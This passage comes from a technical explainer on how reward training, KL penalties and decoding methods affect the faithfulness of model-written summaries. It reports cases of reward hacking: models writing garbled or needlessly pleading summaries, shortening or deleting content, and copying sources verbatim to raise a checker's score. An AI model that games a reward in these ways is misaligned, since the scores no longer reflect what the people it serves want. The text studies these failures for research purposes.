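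Rewarding new wording directly can also make summaries less faithful to the source. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization* (Fu, Xiong and Dong, 2022) trained BART on a reward that combined word overlap with human-written summaries, novelty, coverage and length, with the weight of each learned from the human-written summaries. On CNN/Daily Mail, the share of four-word sequences not found in the source rose from 19 to 71 percent, while the score from a support checker fell from 82.7 to 57.2. Some of that fall may be checker error, because such checkers tend to give higher scores to copied text, and this one gave the human-written summaries only 41.4. On WikiHow, a dataset of how-to articles, novelty rose from 73 to 90 percent and the checker's score hardly changed.

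### Pushing a learned reward too far

In the 2020 follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts again, with larger models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and 64,832 comparisons between summaries. They collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. When choosing between two summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

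Reward training no longer produced a model that mostly copied. The share of two-word sequences that matched the post went from 49 to 46 percent in the larger model and from 49 to 53 percent in the smaller one. Better labelling probably helped, but these models were also first trained to imitate human-written summaries. In 2019, that step alone had kept copying on Reddit down to 6 percent of sentences.

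Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise models against such a reward. They trained several 1.3-billion-parameter models against one reward model with different KL penalties, and labellers compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.10, the KL divergence from the reference model was 3.8, and with β = 0.05 it was 19. As the divergence grew, people's ratings first rose and then fell, while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its predictions were the opposite of people's preferences.

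At a divergence of 250, the summaries were barely English. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and many end with "pls halp". They still conveyed roughly what each post was about, but they also repeated stock phrases. Summaries of posts about a roommate's rent, a broken fridge and a colleague who watched Netflix all include the phrase "tried reasonable compromise", although it is unlikely that all three people had tried a compromise.

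The pleas for help may come from a flaw that the researchers found in a later reward model of the same size. They took summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers were not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The reward model scored the version with the needless question higher about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, and summaries of such posts often should include a question like this.

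This is reward hacking, because the score rose while the people it was meant to represent liked the summaries less. New labels can correct such errors, and Stiennon and colleagues added thousands of comparisons of over-trained models' summaries to the data for their final reward model. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on that reward beat the human-written summaries in 61 percent of comparisons, at a divergence of 18. New labels did not help in 2019, because labellers judged the model's latest summaries throughout training and kept choosing the copied ones.

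## An entailment reward for summaries at two strengths

Training on human feedback led OpenAI's 2019 model to copy from its source text. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues at Google (2023) instead used an automatic checker to reward summaries of XSum's BBC articles when the article supported them. Their model copied hardly more than before. Human raters found its summaries better supported, more concise and more likely to capture a main idea. The model achieved much of this by leaving details out, and a much smaller model trained the same way cut its summaries to about half the normal length.

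### The reward and the weight α

Roit and colleagues started with T5, a family of Google language models, and trained it to imitate XSum's reference summaries. This supervised model then served as the reference model for reward training. The checker was another T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, trained on a public dataset of text pairs labelled for entailment. Let P(x, y) be the probability, according to the checker, that article x entails summary y. The reward for a complete summary is

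(1 − α) × log P(x, y) − α × log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) )

The second term is a KL penalty, since the logarithm averaged over the model's own summaries is the KL divergence. Dividing the whole expression by 1 − α gives the standard objective with β = α/(1 − α), so alignment strength rises as α falls. The two main models used α = 0.2 and α = 0.1, which correspond to β = 0.25 and about 0.11.

Because the reward is a logarithm, the formula for the optimum becomes

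p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × P(x, y)^((1 − α)/α) / Z(x)

The exponent is 4 at α = 0.2 and 9 at α = 0.1. Suppose the checker gives a probability of 0.3 to a summary with a doubtful detail and 0.95 to the same summary without it. At the optimum, the odds of the version without the detail relative to the version with it grow by a factor of about 100 at α = 0.2 and about 32,000 at α = 0.1.

Copying the source gains much less. If a verbatim copy scores 0.99, its odds against the 0.95 summary grow by a factor of only 1.2 or 1.4, depending on the alignment strength. A copy that started out 39 times less likely would overtake the summary only if α fell to about 0.011. This reward strongly favours removing doubtful content, but it can increase only slightly once the checker is nearly certain.

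### Results at the two settings

Raters judged summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters for each summary. They answered a yes-or-no question about each quality, such as support from the article, and were told to answer no if the summary fell even slightly short on it. The other figures cover the whole test set. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with the BBC's own sentence.

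| Measure | Supervised model | α = 0.2, temperature 0.3 | α = 0.1, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the checker | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures a main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Copy coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Copy density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
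| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

At α = 0.1, the share of supported summaries rose by 31 points according to the checker and by 29 points according to the raters, so the model was clearly not just learning to exploit the checker's errors. The 12-point gain that the raters found at α = 0.2 is less certain. The paper's margins of error, about 5 or 6 points, are too narrow because they treat three ratings of the same summary as independent.

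Copying explains little of the improvement. An 18-word summary copied in one piece would have a density of 18, but the average density at α = 0.1 was below 1. Coverage did rise by 6 points. On the control curve that Ladhak and colleagues built for headlines, a rise of that size went with about 3 points of extra faithfulness. The curve comes from different data, but 3 points is much less than the 29-point improvement here.

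The fall in ROUGE-1 is not a great concern, because a summary loses overlap when it leaves out facts that the journalists added. Raters judged only 23.6 percent of the BBC's own sentences to be supported, a lower share than for any model's summaries.

Roit and colleagues also tried using the checker without a reward. In one version, they trained only on the 60 percent of reference summaries that the checker accepted. In another, they labelled every training example as supported or not and asked for a supported summary at test time, much as Filippova had done for tables. The checker accepted 74.5 percent of summaries after filtering and 71.6 percent after labelling. Raters judged 31.3 percent of the summaries from the model trained on filtered data to be supported, barely more than for the ordinary supervised model. Both methods train the model to imitate reference summaries, whereas a reward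 also responds to the model's own mistakes.

On Reddit posts, the checker already accepted 94.1 percent of the supervised model's summaries. Reward training raised this to 99.4 percent and shortened the summaries only slightly, from 27.7 to 26.6 words. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.2 points. The changes on XSum were probably larger because the supervised model had learned to add more unsupported content there.

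### Why people were stricter than the checker

The checker accepted 94.7 percent of the summaries at α = 0.1, but raters found only 56.6 percent supported. The gap was already 37 points for the supervised model, so reward training did not create it. To explain it, Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries, out of 100 at α = 0.1, that most raters had rejected. Five contradicted the article and another five contained major inventions. In 28, the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role. The checker had accepted most of these.

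One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. O'Malley was the United States ambassador to Ireland from 2014 to January 2017, so the title is correct if "Irish ambassador" means the ambassador to Ireland, but the article doesn't support it. Roit and colleagues suspect that the checker used knowledge from its training, so it may have accepted the title without evidence from the article.

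Ding and colleagues would label this summary Out-Dependent, since it follows from the article only with outside knowledge. When they gave GPT-5 the web pages their annotators had consulted, its Out-Dependent labels became more precise, but it did not find a larger share of the Out-Dependent sentences. The hard part seems to be noticing that a fact came from outside the document, even when the checker has good information about the fact.

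Reward training can do little about such additions. If the checker gives the O'Malley summary a probability of 0.99, the factor 0.99⁹ is about 0.91, so even at α = 0.1 the summary stays nearly as likely as before training, apart from the rescaling that applies to every summary. The supervised model had learned from thousands of BBC sentences that people's names come with titles, and the reward did little to discourage adding them.

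Accepting the title is reasonable under the tolerant view of hallucination, but the checker's decisions did not consistently follow that view. It had no list of reliable facts, and many of the small additions it accepted may have been false. Roit and colleagues don't report how many of the 28 were true.

### Separating α from temperature

The two main models differed in both α and temperature, so the results above cannot show which of them mattered. Roit and colleagues also compared 11-billion-parameter models trained with α between 0.1 and 0.5, each at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. (A caption in the paper's appendix swaps the settings of the two main models, but these runs fit the assignment in the table.)

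At either temperature, lowering α raised the checker's score and copy coverage, lowered ROUGE-1, and shortened the summaries. Raising the temperature at a fixed α also raised the checker's score and lowered ROUGE-1. The higher-scoring of the two main models had both a lower α and a higher temperature, so α accounts for only part of the 11.5-point difference in their checker scores.

The effect of temperature is surprising, because random sampling usually makes summaries less faithful. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026), a support checker gave BART's XSum summaries an average score of 61.9 with beam search and 19.2 with random sampling, before any reward training.

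Roit and colleagues explain that temperature affects which words a model samples during training. For example, if the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, then at a temperature of 0.3 it picks them about 98.3, 1.5 and 0.15 percent of the time. If the third word would make the summary supported by the source, the model will rarely write it and so rarely be rewarded for it. At a temperature of 1, the model picks that word 10 percent of the time.

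This gives no reason to raise the temperature of a finished model. Roit and colleagues apparently used the same temperature in training and in testing, so their results do not separate the effects of the two. Training at a temperature of 1 and then generating at 0.3 might have worked even better.

Unexpectedly, at the same α, models trained at temperature 0.3 used more words from the article than those trained at temperature 1, even though the checker less often classified their summaries as supported.

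### Leaving details out

Roit and colleagues followed the α = 0.2 model through training to see how its summaries came to pass the checker. They sampled 200 articles, generated a summary of each every 4,000 steps, and picked out 60 cases where the checker's label had changed. In most of these, the label changed from unsupported to supported.

In 27 of the 60 cases, the model dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or a reason. In 13, it replaced something specific with a broader description. For example, in one summary about two astronauts, landing in Florida became returning to Earth. The main claim changed in 16 cases, and in 8 the model swapped one person or thing for another. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

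Shorter summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong, so cutting words at random would also have raised the scores. For a rough estimate, suppose every word carries the same risk of an unsupported claim. Shortening the average summary from 21.7 to 17.7 words would then raise the supported share from 27.3 percent to

0.273^(17.7/21.7) ≈ 35 percent

Raters found 56.6 percent supported at α = 0.1. The model must have been fairly good at choosing what to remove or reword, since cutting at random would have produced only about a quarter of the gain.

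In other settings, length can explain the whole difference. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 50 concise and 50 verbose answers drawn from retrieved passages. The concise answers had higher faithfulness scores, but the advantage disappeared after adjusting for length.

It is harder to say whether leaving out details harmed the summaries. Pham and colleagues cite Roit and colleagues' work as evidence that an entailment reward can make summaries more consistent but less informative. The raters' answers seem to suggest otherwise, since more of the shorter summaries captured a main idea. But none of the four questions was about whether anything useful was missing. The fourth was about whether the summary was understandable, and almost all were. The conciseness question even favoured omission, because raters had to answer no if a summary included any detail that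 was not central.

One of the paper's examples shows what the raters' questions could miss. An early summary described the death of a boy, aged three, at a water park and added that police had arrested two people for suspected manslaughter. The later version left out the suspected crime and changed the boy's age to four. The checker rejected the first version and accepted the second, but it gives only one verdict per summary, so we can't tell which change made the difference. If the age was the only error, the model also removed a supported fact that many readers would want.

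Rewarding detail as well would discourage omission, but it can encourage padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward based on factuality led a model to add true but general statements barely related to the question. Its answers won 36.9 percent of comparisons with those of the original model. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4 percent, and the answers were also more accurate and more detailed than the original model's. When the researchers gave detail much more weight, the model made 88 percent more factual claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7 percent.

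### The smallest model

Roit and colleagues repeated the α = 0.2 training with T5 models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The checker's score rose well above the supervised level for all three. Summary length changed only slightly for the two larger models, but the smallest model's summaries ended up about half as long as the references.

This was reward hacking, since the model got higher scores by no longer summarising properly. By the same rough estimate, deleting a random half of each summary would raise the smallest model's checker score from 52 to about 72 percent. That model could earn much of the available reward without learning to tell supported details from unsupported ones.

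Roit and colleagues suggest two reasons why size mattered. A larger model may generalise better, which makes it easier to score well on the checker and still write a normal summary. Its reference model is also larger, and may be better at giving low probability to uninformative or copied summaries. The KL penalty for those summaries would then be larger.

There is some evidence for the second reason. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 model of about 250 million parameters on XSum with the same kind of entailment reward, but penalised it for moving away from a supervised model with 3 billion parameters rather than from its own starting point. The small model's summaries then overlapped more with the references than they did under Roit and colleagues' method, and were more consistent with the articles than the larger model's.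 The comparison does not isolate the quality of the penalty, because staying close to a better summariser also teaches the small model to summarise better.

The training settings may have contributed too. Roit and colleagues searched for good settings with the 11-billion-parameter model and used the same ones for the 220-million-parameter model. They also report test results for a model of this smaller size that did not collapse. Its summaries averaged 17.7 words, and raters found 38.3 percent of them supported, compared with 27.3 percent for the supervised 11-billion-parameter model. One table lists this small model as weakly regularised and another as strongly regularised, so its α is unclear. Still, it shows that a small model could benefit from the reward without halving the length of its summaries.

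Studies of other tasks show no consistent effect of model size on reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less reward hacking in larger models, but the lowest rate was still 11.9 percent, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to exploit a weak checker of medical answers at similar rates.

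Larger models can also start to decline sooner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training with a reward model that reasons before it scores. An 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest quality of any size tested, but peaked at about step 130. A 4-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 320, and two smaller models peaked near the end of the run. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists mixed results from earlier research. For example, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one in one study, while the size of the trained model made little difference in another.

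For summaries, changing the training data may help small models more than adding parameters. Ye and colleagues generated pairs of similarly worded summaries, scored them with two fairly weak checkers, and kept only the pairs in which both checkers scored the same summary higher. They then trained models to favour the higher-scoring summary. BART, with 406 million parameters, about matched much larger models in factual consistency, and none of the models lost its ability to summarise. The similar wording may partly explain this, because two nearly identical summaries give a model little opportunity to learn that shorter is better.

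## Rewriting arguments at different alignment strengths

Roit and colleagues had to train a new model for every alignment strength they wanted to compare. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu and colleagues show how to estimate the results for other strengths from a single trained model. They tried the method on a model that rewrites lists of arguments for and against a proposal as prose. At a very low strength, the model added an argument that was not in the lists. At a higher strength, it restated the given arguments faithfully. At an even higher strength, it copied them word for word and produced some broken text.

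### Every strength from one trained model

The method starts from the formula for the optimum. Let p_β be the best possible model at penalty weight β:

p_β(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Solving for the factor that contains the reward gives

exp( r(x, y)/β ) = Z(x) × p_β(y|x) / p₀(y|x)

The ratio between the two models' probabilities therefore shows how much reward each output earned relative to the others, even to someone who doesn't have the reward model. Now suppose a developer wants λ times the strength, which means a penalty weight of β/λ. Dividing r by β/λ is the same as multiplying r/β by λ, and that raises the reward factor to the power λ:

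p_β/λ(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) × [ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ]^λ

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the second equation into the third brings in Z(x)^λ. This is the same for every output, so it disappears in the rescaling and leaves

p_β/λ(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^(1−λ) × p_β(y|x)^λ

This formula no longer contains the reward. For λ between 0 and 1, it gives a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. It gives the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Above 1, the exponent on p₀ is negative, so the formula extrapolates beyond the trained model and exaggerates whatever training changed. In the earlier example with three possible summaries, λ = 5 turns the probabilities at β = 0.1 into those at β = 0.02, where 79 percent of outputs are copies.

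### Mixing one token at a time

Like Z(x), the rescaling factor is impossible to compute for whole texts, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to each next token instead. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Apart from a constant, a logit is the logarithm of a probability, so multiplying powers of probabilities amounts to adding weighted logits. The mixed model's next-token probabilities are

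softmax[ λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits ]

Suppose a model has just restated an argument for cancelling student debt, and three tokens could come next. "They" would begin an extra argument that is not on the list. "However" would introduce the listed argument against in new words, and "Discharging" would begin a verbatim copy of it. With invented logits:

| Next token | Reference logit | Trained logit | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
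|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They (addition) | 3 | 1 | 73% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| However (rewrite) | 2 | 3 | 27% | 84% | 88% | 27% |
| Discharging (copy) | −2 | 0 | 0.5% | 4% | 12% | 73% |

At λ = 5, the mixed logit is 5 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 7 for "However" (rewriting) and 5 × 0 − 4 × (−2) = 8 for "Discharging" (copying). Training raised the logit for copying by 2 and the logit for rewriting by only 1. Copying is 4 points behind at λ = 0 and gains 1 point for each unit of λ, so the two logits are equal at λ = 4. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) uses the same formula to adjust how much weight a model gives to its context. It proves that any two tokens swap order at most once as the weight rises, and that the odds between them can shift without limit when the weight is above 1.

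Mixing token by token only approximates the exact formula. It rescales the probabilities at every step by an amount that depends on the words so far, which makes some whole texts too likely and others too unlikely. The derivation also starts from an optimum that trained models only approximate.

Running two models at once doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the mix to find a promising strength and then retraining at that strength. They did this with Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained at β = 0.1, after results from the mix suggested that half the strength (β = 0.2) would work almost as well. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, compared with 7.37 for the original, and solved 30.0 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 12.7 percent.

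### The same two arguments at three settings

For the rewriting task, the researchers gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, arguments for and against a proposal on a sensitive topic. The model had to turn them into natural prose without adding anything. A second copy of PaLM 2 served as the reward model. People had labelled earlier rewrites 1 if they contained no hallucination and 0 if they did, and the reward model learned to predict these labels. On held-out examples it had an ROC AUC of 0.986, which means it would score a random clean rewrite above a random hallucinated one 98.6 percent of the time.

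Liu and colleagues trained the rewriting model at β = 0.1 and then generated text at eight values of λ from 0.011 to 10, which correspond to penalty weights from about 9 down to 0.01. Their paper prints outputs at three of these settings, all for one question about student debt. The argument for cancelling the debt is that it is unfair to deny student debtors the bankruptcy protection that other debtors have. The argument against is that cancellation would only be a temporary fix for the larger problem of college costs.

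| λ | Equivalent β | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 9 | Restates both arguments, but adds that student debt hits low-income borrowers disproportionately and that forgiveness would be costly |
| 2 | 0.05 | Restates both arguments, introducing one as in favour of forgiveness and the other as against it |
| 5 | 0.02 | Copies both arguments in full, with the stray fragments "301" and "text20" between them |

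Copying changes less than this summary suggests. The outputs at λ = 0.011 and λ = 2 already repeat 15 consecutive words from each argument. By the formulas from *Newsroom*, the printed part of the output at λ = 2 has a copy coverage of about 0.75 and a copy density of about 9. At λ = 5 these rise to about 0.95 and nearly 18, if the stray fragments count as two words. The model copied most of each argument at all three settings, and at λ = 5 it also left out the phrases that introduced the arguments.

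Without those introductions, the output presents two opposing opinions as facts, and a reader may not realise that they come from two sides of a debate. Liu and colleagues describe the copying as reward hacking, which seems right for this task because the user asked for prose and already had the list.

### What the reward left out

The reward depended only on whether the rewrite contained added content, not on whether the prose was natural or covered every argument, so a model could also score well by dropping an argument. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024), treated dropped arguments as a separate kind of error in much the same task.

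Chang and colleagues trained an older Google model on 80 examples of the task. At a temperature of 0.7, 20 percent of its responses contained errors. These included added and dropped arguments, slight changes of meaning (such as "consensus" becoming "unanimity"), and arguments in favour presented as arguments against. A reward that checks only for new content could easily miss an argument presented on the wrong side. Their classifiers detected clear cases of dropped arguments (ROC AUC 0.905) nearly as well as added ones (0.953). A reward that covered both kinds of error therefore seems feasible, although verbatim copies would still get a perfect score.

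The evidence that the rewriting model went from inventing content to writing faithful prose to copying is limited to three outputs for one question, chosen as illustrations. Liu and colleagues describe a language-model rater for spotting added arguments, but report no hallucination rate at any value of λ. None of the printed outputs comes from the trained model itself (λ = 1).

The datasets were small, too. The reinforcement learning used 91 examples, split into 60 for training, 20 for validation and 11 for evaluation, so a single bad rewrite in the evaluation set changes the error rate by about 9 percentage points. The paper also gives the total for the reward data as 1,888, but its three splits of 723, 242 and 223 add up to 1,188, probably because one digit is a misprint.

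Training on so few examples may matter less than it seems, because the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, which limits how much the model can memorise. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, using 300 examples of answers on controversial topics. They found no perceptible overfitting, and the model did equally well on 30 topics outside its training data. But they measured the neutrality and quality of answers, not whether the model added arguments, and they had over three times as many examples.

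### Did the reward or the extrapolation break the text?

The method could have caused the broken text at λ = 5. Liu and colleagues checked their approximation against T5 models retrained at each strength, using PaLM 2 to judge summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. The mixed and retrained models won about equally often, even above λ = 1. A weaker penalty than the original β = 0.1 gave better summaries.

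The approximation did less well on a second measure, which tests whether a model gives a higher average log probability per token to the summary that people preferred. On this measure, the mixed and retrained models differed more as λ rose, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is poor above λ = 1. They report no retrained models for the argument task, so it is unclear whether a PaLM 2 model trained at β = 0.02 would also produce "text20".

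There is a plausible way for extrapolation alone to produce such fragments. The mix multiplies each token's trained probability by (trained probability / reference probability)^(λ−1). Suppose a sensible token has a probability of 0.9 in the trained model and 0.6 in the reference model. A stray token has one chance in a million in the trained model and one in a hundred million in the reference model. Their weights before rescaling are:

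| λ | Sensible token | Stray token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 10⁻⁶ × 100 = 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.9 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 4.6 | 10⁻⁶ × 100⁴ = 100 |

If these were the only options, the model would almost never write the stray token at λ = 2 but would write it about 96 percent of the time at λ = 5. A model hardly ever produces a token that rare during training, so the reward can't correct it, and the hundredfold difference in probability may just be an accident of training. If such tokens became likely in a model retrained at the higher strength, it would produce them and could then lose reward for them. Even then, a reward model that detects only added arguments might not penalize a stray number.

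Other cases of extrapolation support this explanation. The Zephyr chat model also became less coherent at λ = 10, although it was trained on general preferences, not copying. *LoX* (2025) reports that extrapolating the weights of safety-trained models too far led to broken completions. But extrapolation does not always break text. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model to imitate a mix at λ = 10. The trained model used about half as many tokens as the reference model and solved 81.6 percent of one set of maths problems, compared with the reference model's 80.2 percent.

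The copying more likely reflects the reward, since nothing would have led the reward model to score a verbatim copy lower. Extrapolation may still have made the copying appear at too low a strength. If the reward ran from 0 to 1 like the human labels, a copy that started out 99 times less likely than a rewrite would need about 0.09 more reward than the rewrite to become equally likely at β = 0.02. A good reward model might not score a faithful rewrite and a copy that differently.

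Pham and colleagues use the same formula for the optimum to argue that no β prevents copying, because a larger β reduces copying only by also reducing the gain in reward. They are right that every strength favours whatever earns more reward. But in the three-summary and token examples, most additions disappear before copying dominates, so an intermediate strength can still be useful when the reference model rarely copies.

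### A reward for length alone

Liu and colleagues also tested their method with a deliberately crude reward. They trained a small T5 model to summarise XSum articles at β = 0.1, giving summaries of 40 to 50 tokens a reward of 0 and all others −1. As λ rose, both the mixed and the retrained models produced summaries in this range more often, and the two types of model produced summaries of similar length. Over the same increase in λ, the summaries' win rate against the reference model's, as judged by PaLM 2, fell steadily.

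The researchers point out that a model could earn the full reward of 0 by copying the article's first 45 tokens, though they do not report that theirs did. A proper summary of the same length earns the same reward, so at the optimum the relative odds of the two stay the same at every alignment strength.

Copying could still increase overall if copies were more common among outputs of 40 to 50 tokens than among shorter ones. This is plausible because a model trained to imitate XSum's short reference summaries would have had little training in writing good summaries of the rewarded length. A reward can therefore increase copying indirectly, by pushing a model towards a kind of output in which copying was already common.

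### Later tests of adjustable strength

Researchers have since tested adjustable strength mostly on chat and reasoning. Zhu and colleagues ran decoding-time realignment at λ = 2 on four chat models. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.2 to 36.5 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 20.2 to 28.6 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For two smaller models, it fell from 8.4 and 11.4 percent to 4.5 percent. The paper reports identical AlpacaEval results for both at λ = 2, so at least one may be a mistake.

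In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) built the adjustment into a single model by adding one trained layer. As λ increased from 0 to 1 to 2, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 8.3 to 45.1 to 50.3 percent, while its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 82.2 to 72.7 to 65.5 percent. The best strength evidently depends on the task, but neither study tested a task where the output had to stay faithful to a source.

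Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested summaries with a different control. They added a fixed vector, at varying strengths, to a model's internal activations to change a summary's tone, topic or reading level. Above a strength of 2, the models invented facts that suited the requested property, and at still higher strengths they began to repeat words. Stronger pressure therefore led to invention here, whereas in the student-debt example it made invention disappear. The difference makes sense, because the vector pushed towards properties such as a positive tone and nothing rewarded the models for making claims the source supported. Larger models stayed faithful and coherent at strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones.

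*SCOPE* (2025) comes closer to providing the missing curve of faithfulness against alignment strength. It plots automatic faithfulness scores for ToTTo and XSum as the noise added during generation increases. On XSum, the score falls and then rises slightly. But the setting controls noise, not reward strength, so the curve cannot show when a faithful model starts to copy.

Retraining at several strengths avoids the problems of extrapolation. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward for answers without factual errors and varied the KL weight, β. At β = 0.001 the model hallucinated less, but only because it gave very short, uninformative answers, and it did worse on AlpacaEval. Those answers still earn a high reward, so the problem can't be detected from the reward alone. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a model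 for giving similar answers to related inputs, and that reward also keeps rising as β falls. For tasks without reference answers, it recommends starting at about β = 0.05 and choosing the final value by accuracy on held-out questions.

Stronger alignment can also make a model less faithful if the reward favours something other than faithfulness. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair differed only in whether the main claim matched or contradicted the position models usually take. After supervised training, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model was 4.2 percentage points less faithful to the contradicting documents than to the matching ones. After preference training, the gap was 31.2 points. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries of contradicting documents that reversed the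 main claim without any indication rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent.

The study compares stages of training rather than strengths of one reward, but its results are relevant to rewriting arguments. The gap was close to zero on political and moral disputes, so a model would probably restate both sides of the student-debt question fairly. A list that included a false medical claim would be riskier, because the model might correct the claim without telling the reader. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference data to favor faithful summaries of disputed documents, which reduced the gap in a smaller model from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

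## Pressure at sampling time: temperature, context weighting and best-of-n

Decoding-time realignment still needs a model trained on a reward, but three other methods work with an ordinary model. A developer can change how randomly the model picks words (the temperature), give the source more weight at each word, or draw several outputs and use a support checker to choose one. Changing the temperature makes little difference to most current models. Extra weight on the source helps most when the source contradicts what the model learned in training, but too much spoils answers that were already right. Choosing among several outputs can help a good deal, but the checker's errors limit the gain.

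### Temperature and beam search

A temperature T changes the model's next-token probabilities p to

p_T(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. Beam search, often used in machine translation, looks for the most probable complete text.

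Reducing randomness in sampling removes errors that happen by chance, but not errors the model has learned. Suppose a summary contains five details, and for each one the model gives the supported word a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding gets all five right, while sampling does so only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If the model instead gives an invented word a probability of 0.6 and the supported word 0.4, greedy decoding writes the invented word every time, while sampling writes the supported word 40 percent of the time.

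*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on BART, using 200 articles from each of two datasets. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which at least two of three raters found no factual error.

| Method | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 45.0 | 92.5 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 43.5 | 98.0 |
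| Nucleus sampling, total 0.9 | 32.0 | 81.5 |

Random sampling lowered scores by 13 points on XSum and 11 on CNN/Daily Mail. Beam search beat greedy decoding only on CNN/Daily Mail. Training on the BBC's sentences in XSum had led BART to add facts, which a more thorough search for probable text does not prevent.

Most newer models are much less sensitive to temperature. In Lee, Park and Lim (2026), *Two Views, Two Strengths*, six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from passages, and a lower temperature raised the average score by only about 0.2 points. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models' scores moved by no more than 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older model, whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. One likely reason is that current chat models already give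 most of their probability to a single next word, so changing the temperature has little effect. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people's summaries were more faithful than models' at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7.

The largest test had mixed results. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database so that a program could mark every answer, and ran 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions were about things not mentioned in the documents, and any specific answer to those counted as fabrication. Across 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware, a temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of cases, but a higher temperature gave the least fabrication in 53 percent.

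Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. The evidence is weak because zero was compared with three higher temperatures, one of which would come out best about 75 percent of the time even if temperature made no difference. The differences were also mostly small. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, the best and worst temperatures for a model were typically about 2 points apart in overall accuracy, whereas the best and worst models were over 70 points apart. Zero had a clearer drawback with inputs of 128,000 tokens or more, where models fell into endless repetition up to 48 times as often as at a temperature of 1.

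### Context-aware decoding

Temperature treats every likely word alike, whether it comes from the source or from the model's training. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence*, separates the two by running the model twice at each step, once with the source and once with only the question or instruction. The next token then comes from

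softmax[ (1 + α) × logits with the source − α × logits without it ]

This is the same as multiplying each token's probability with the source by

( probability with the source / probability without it )^α

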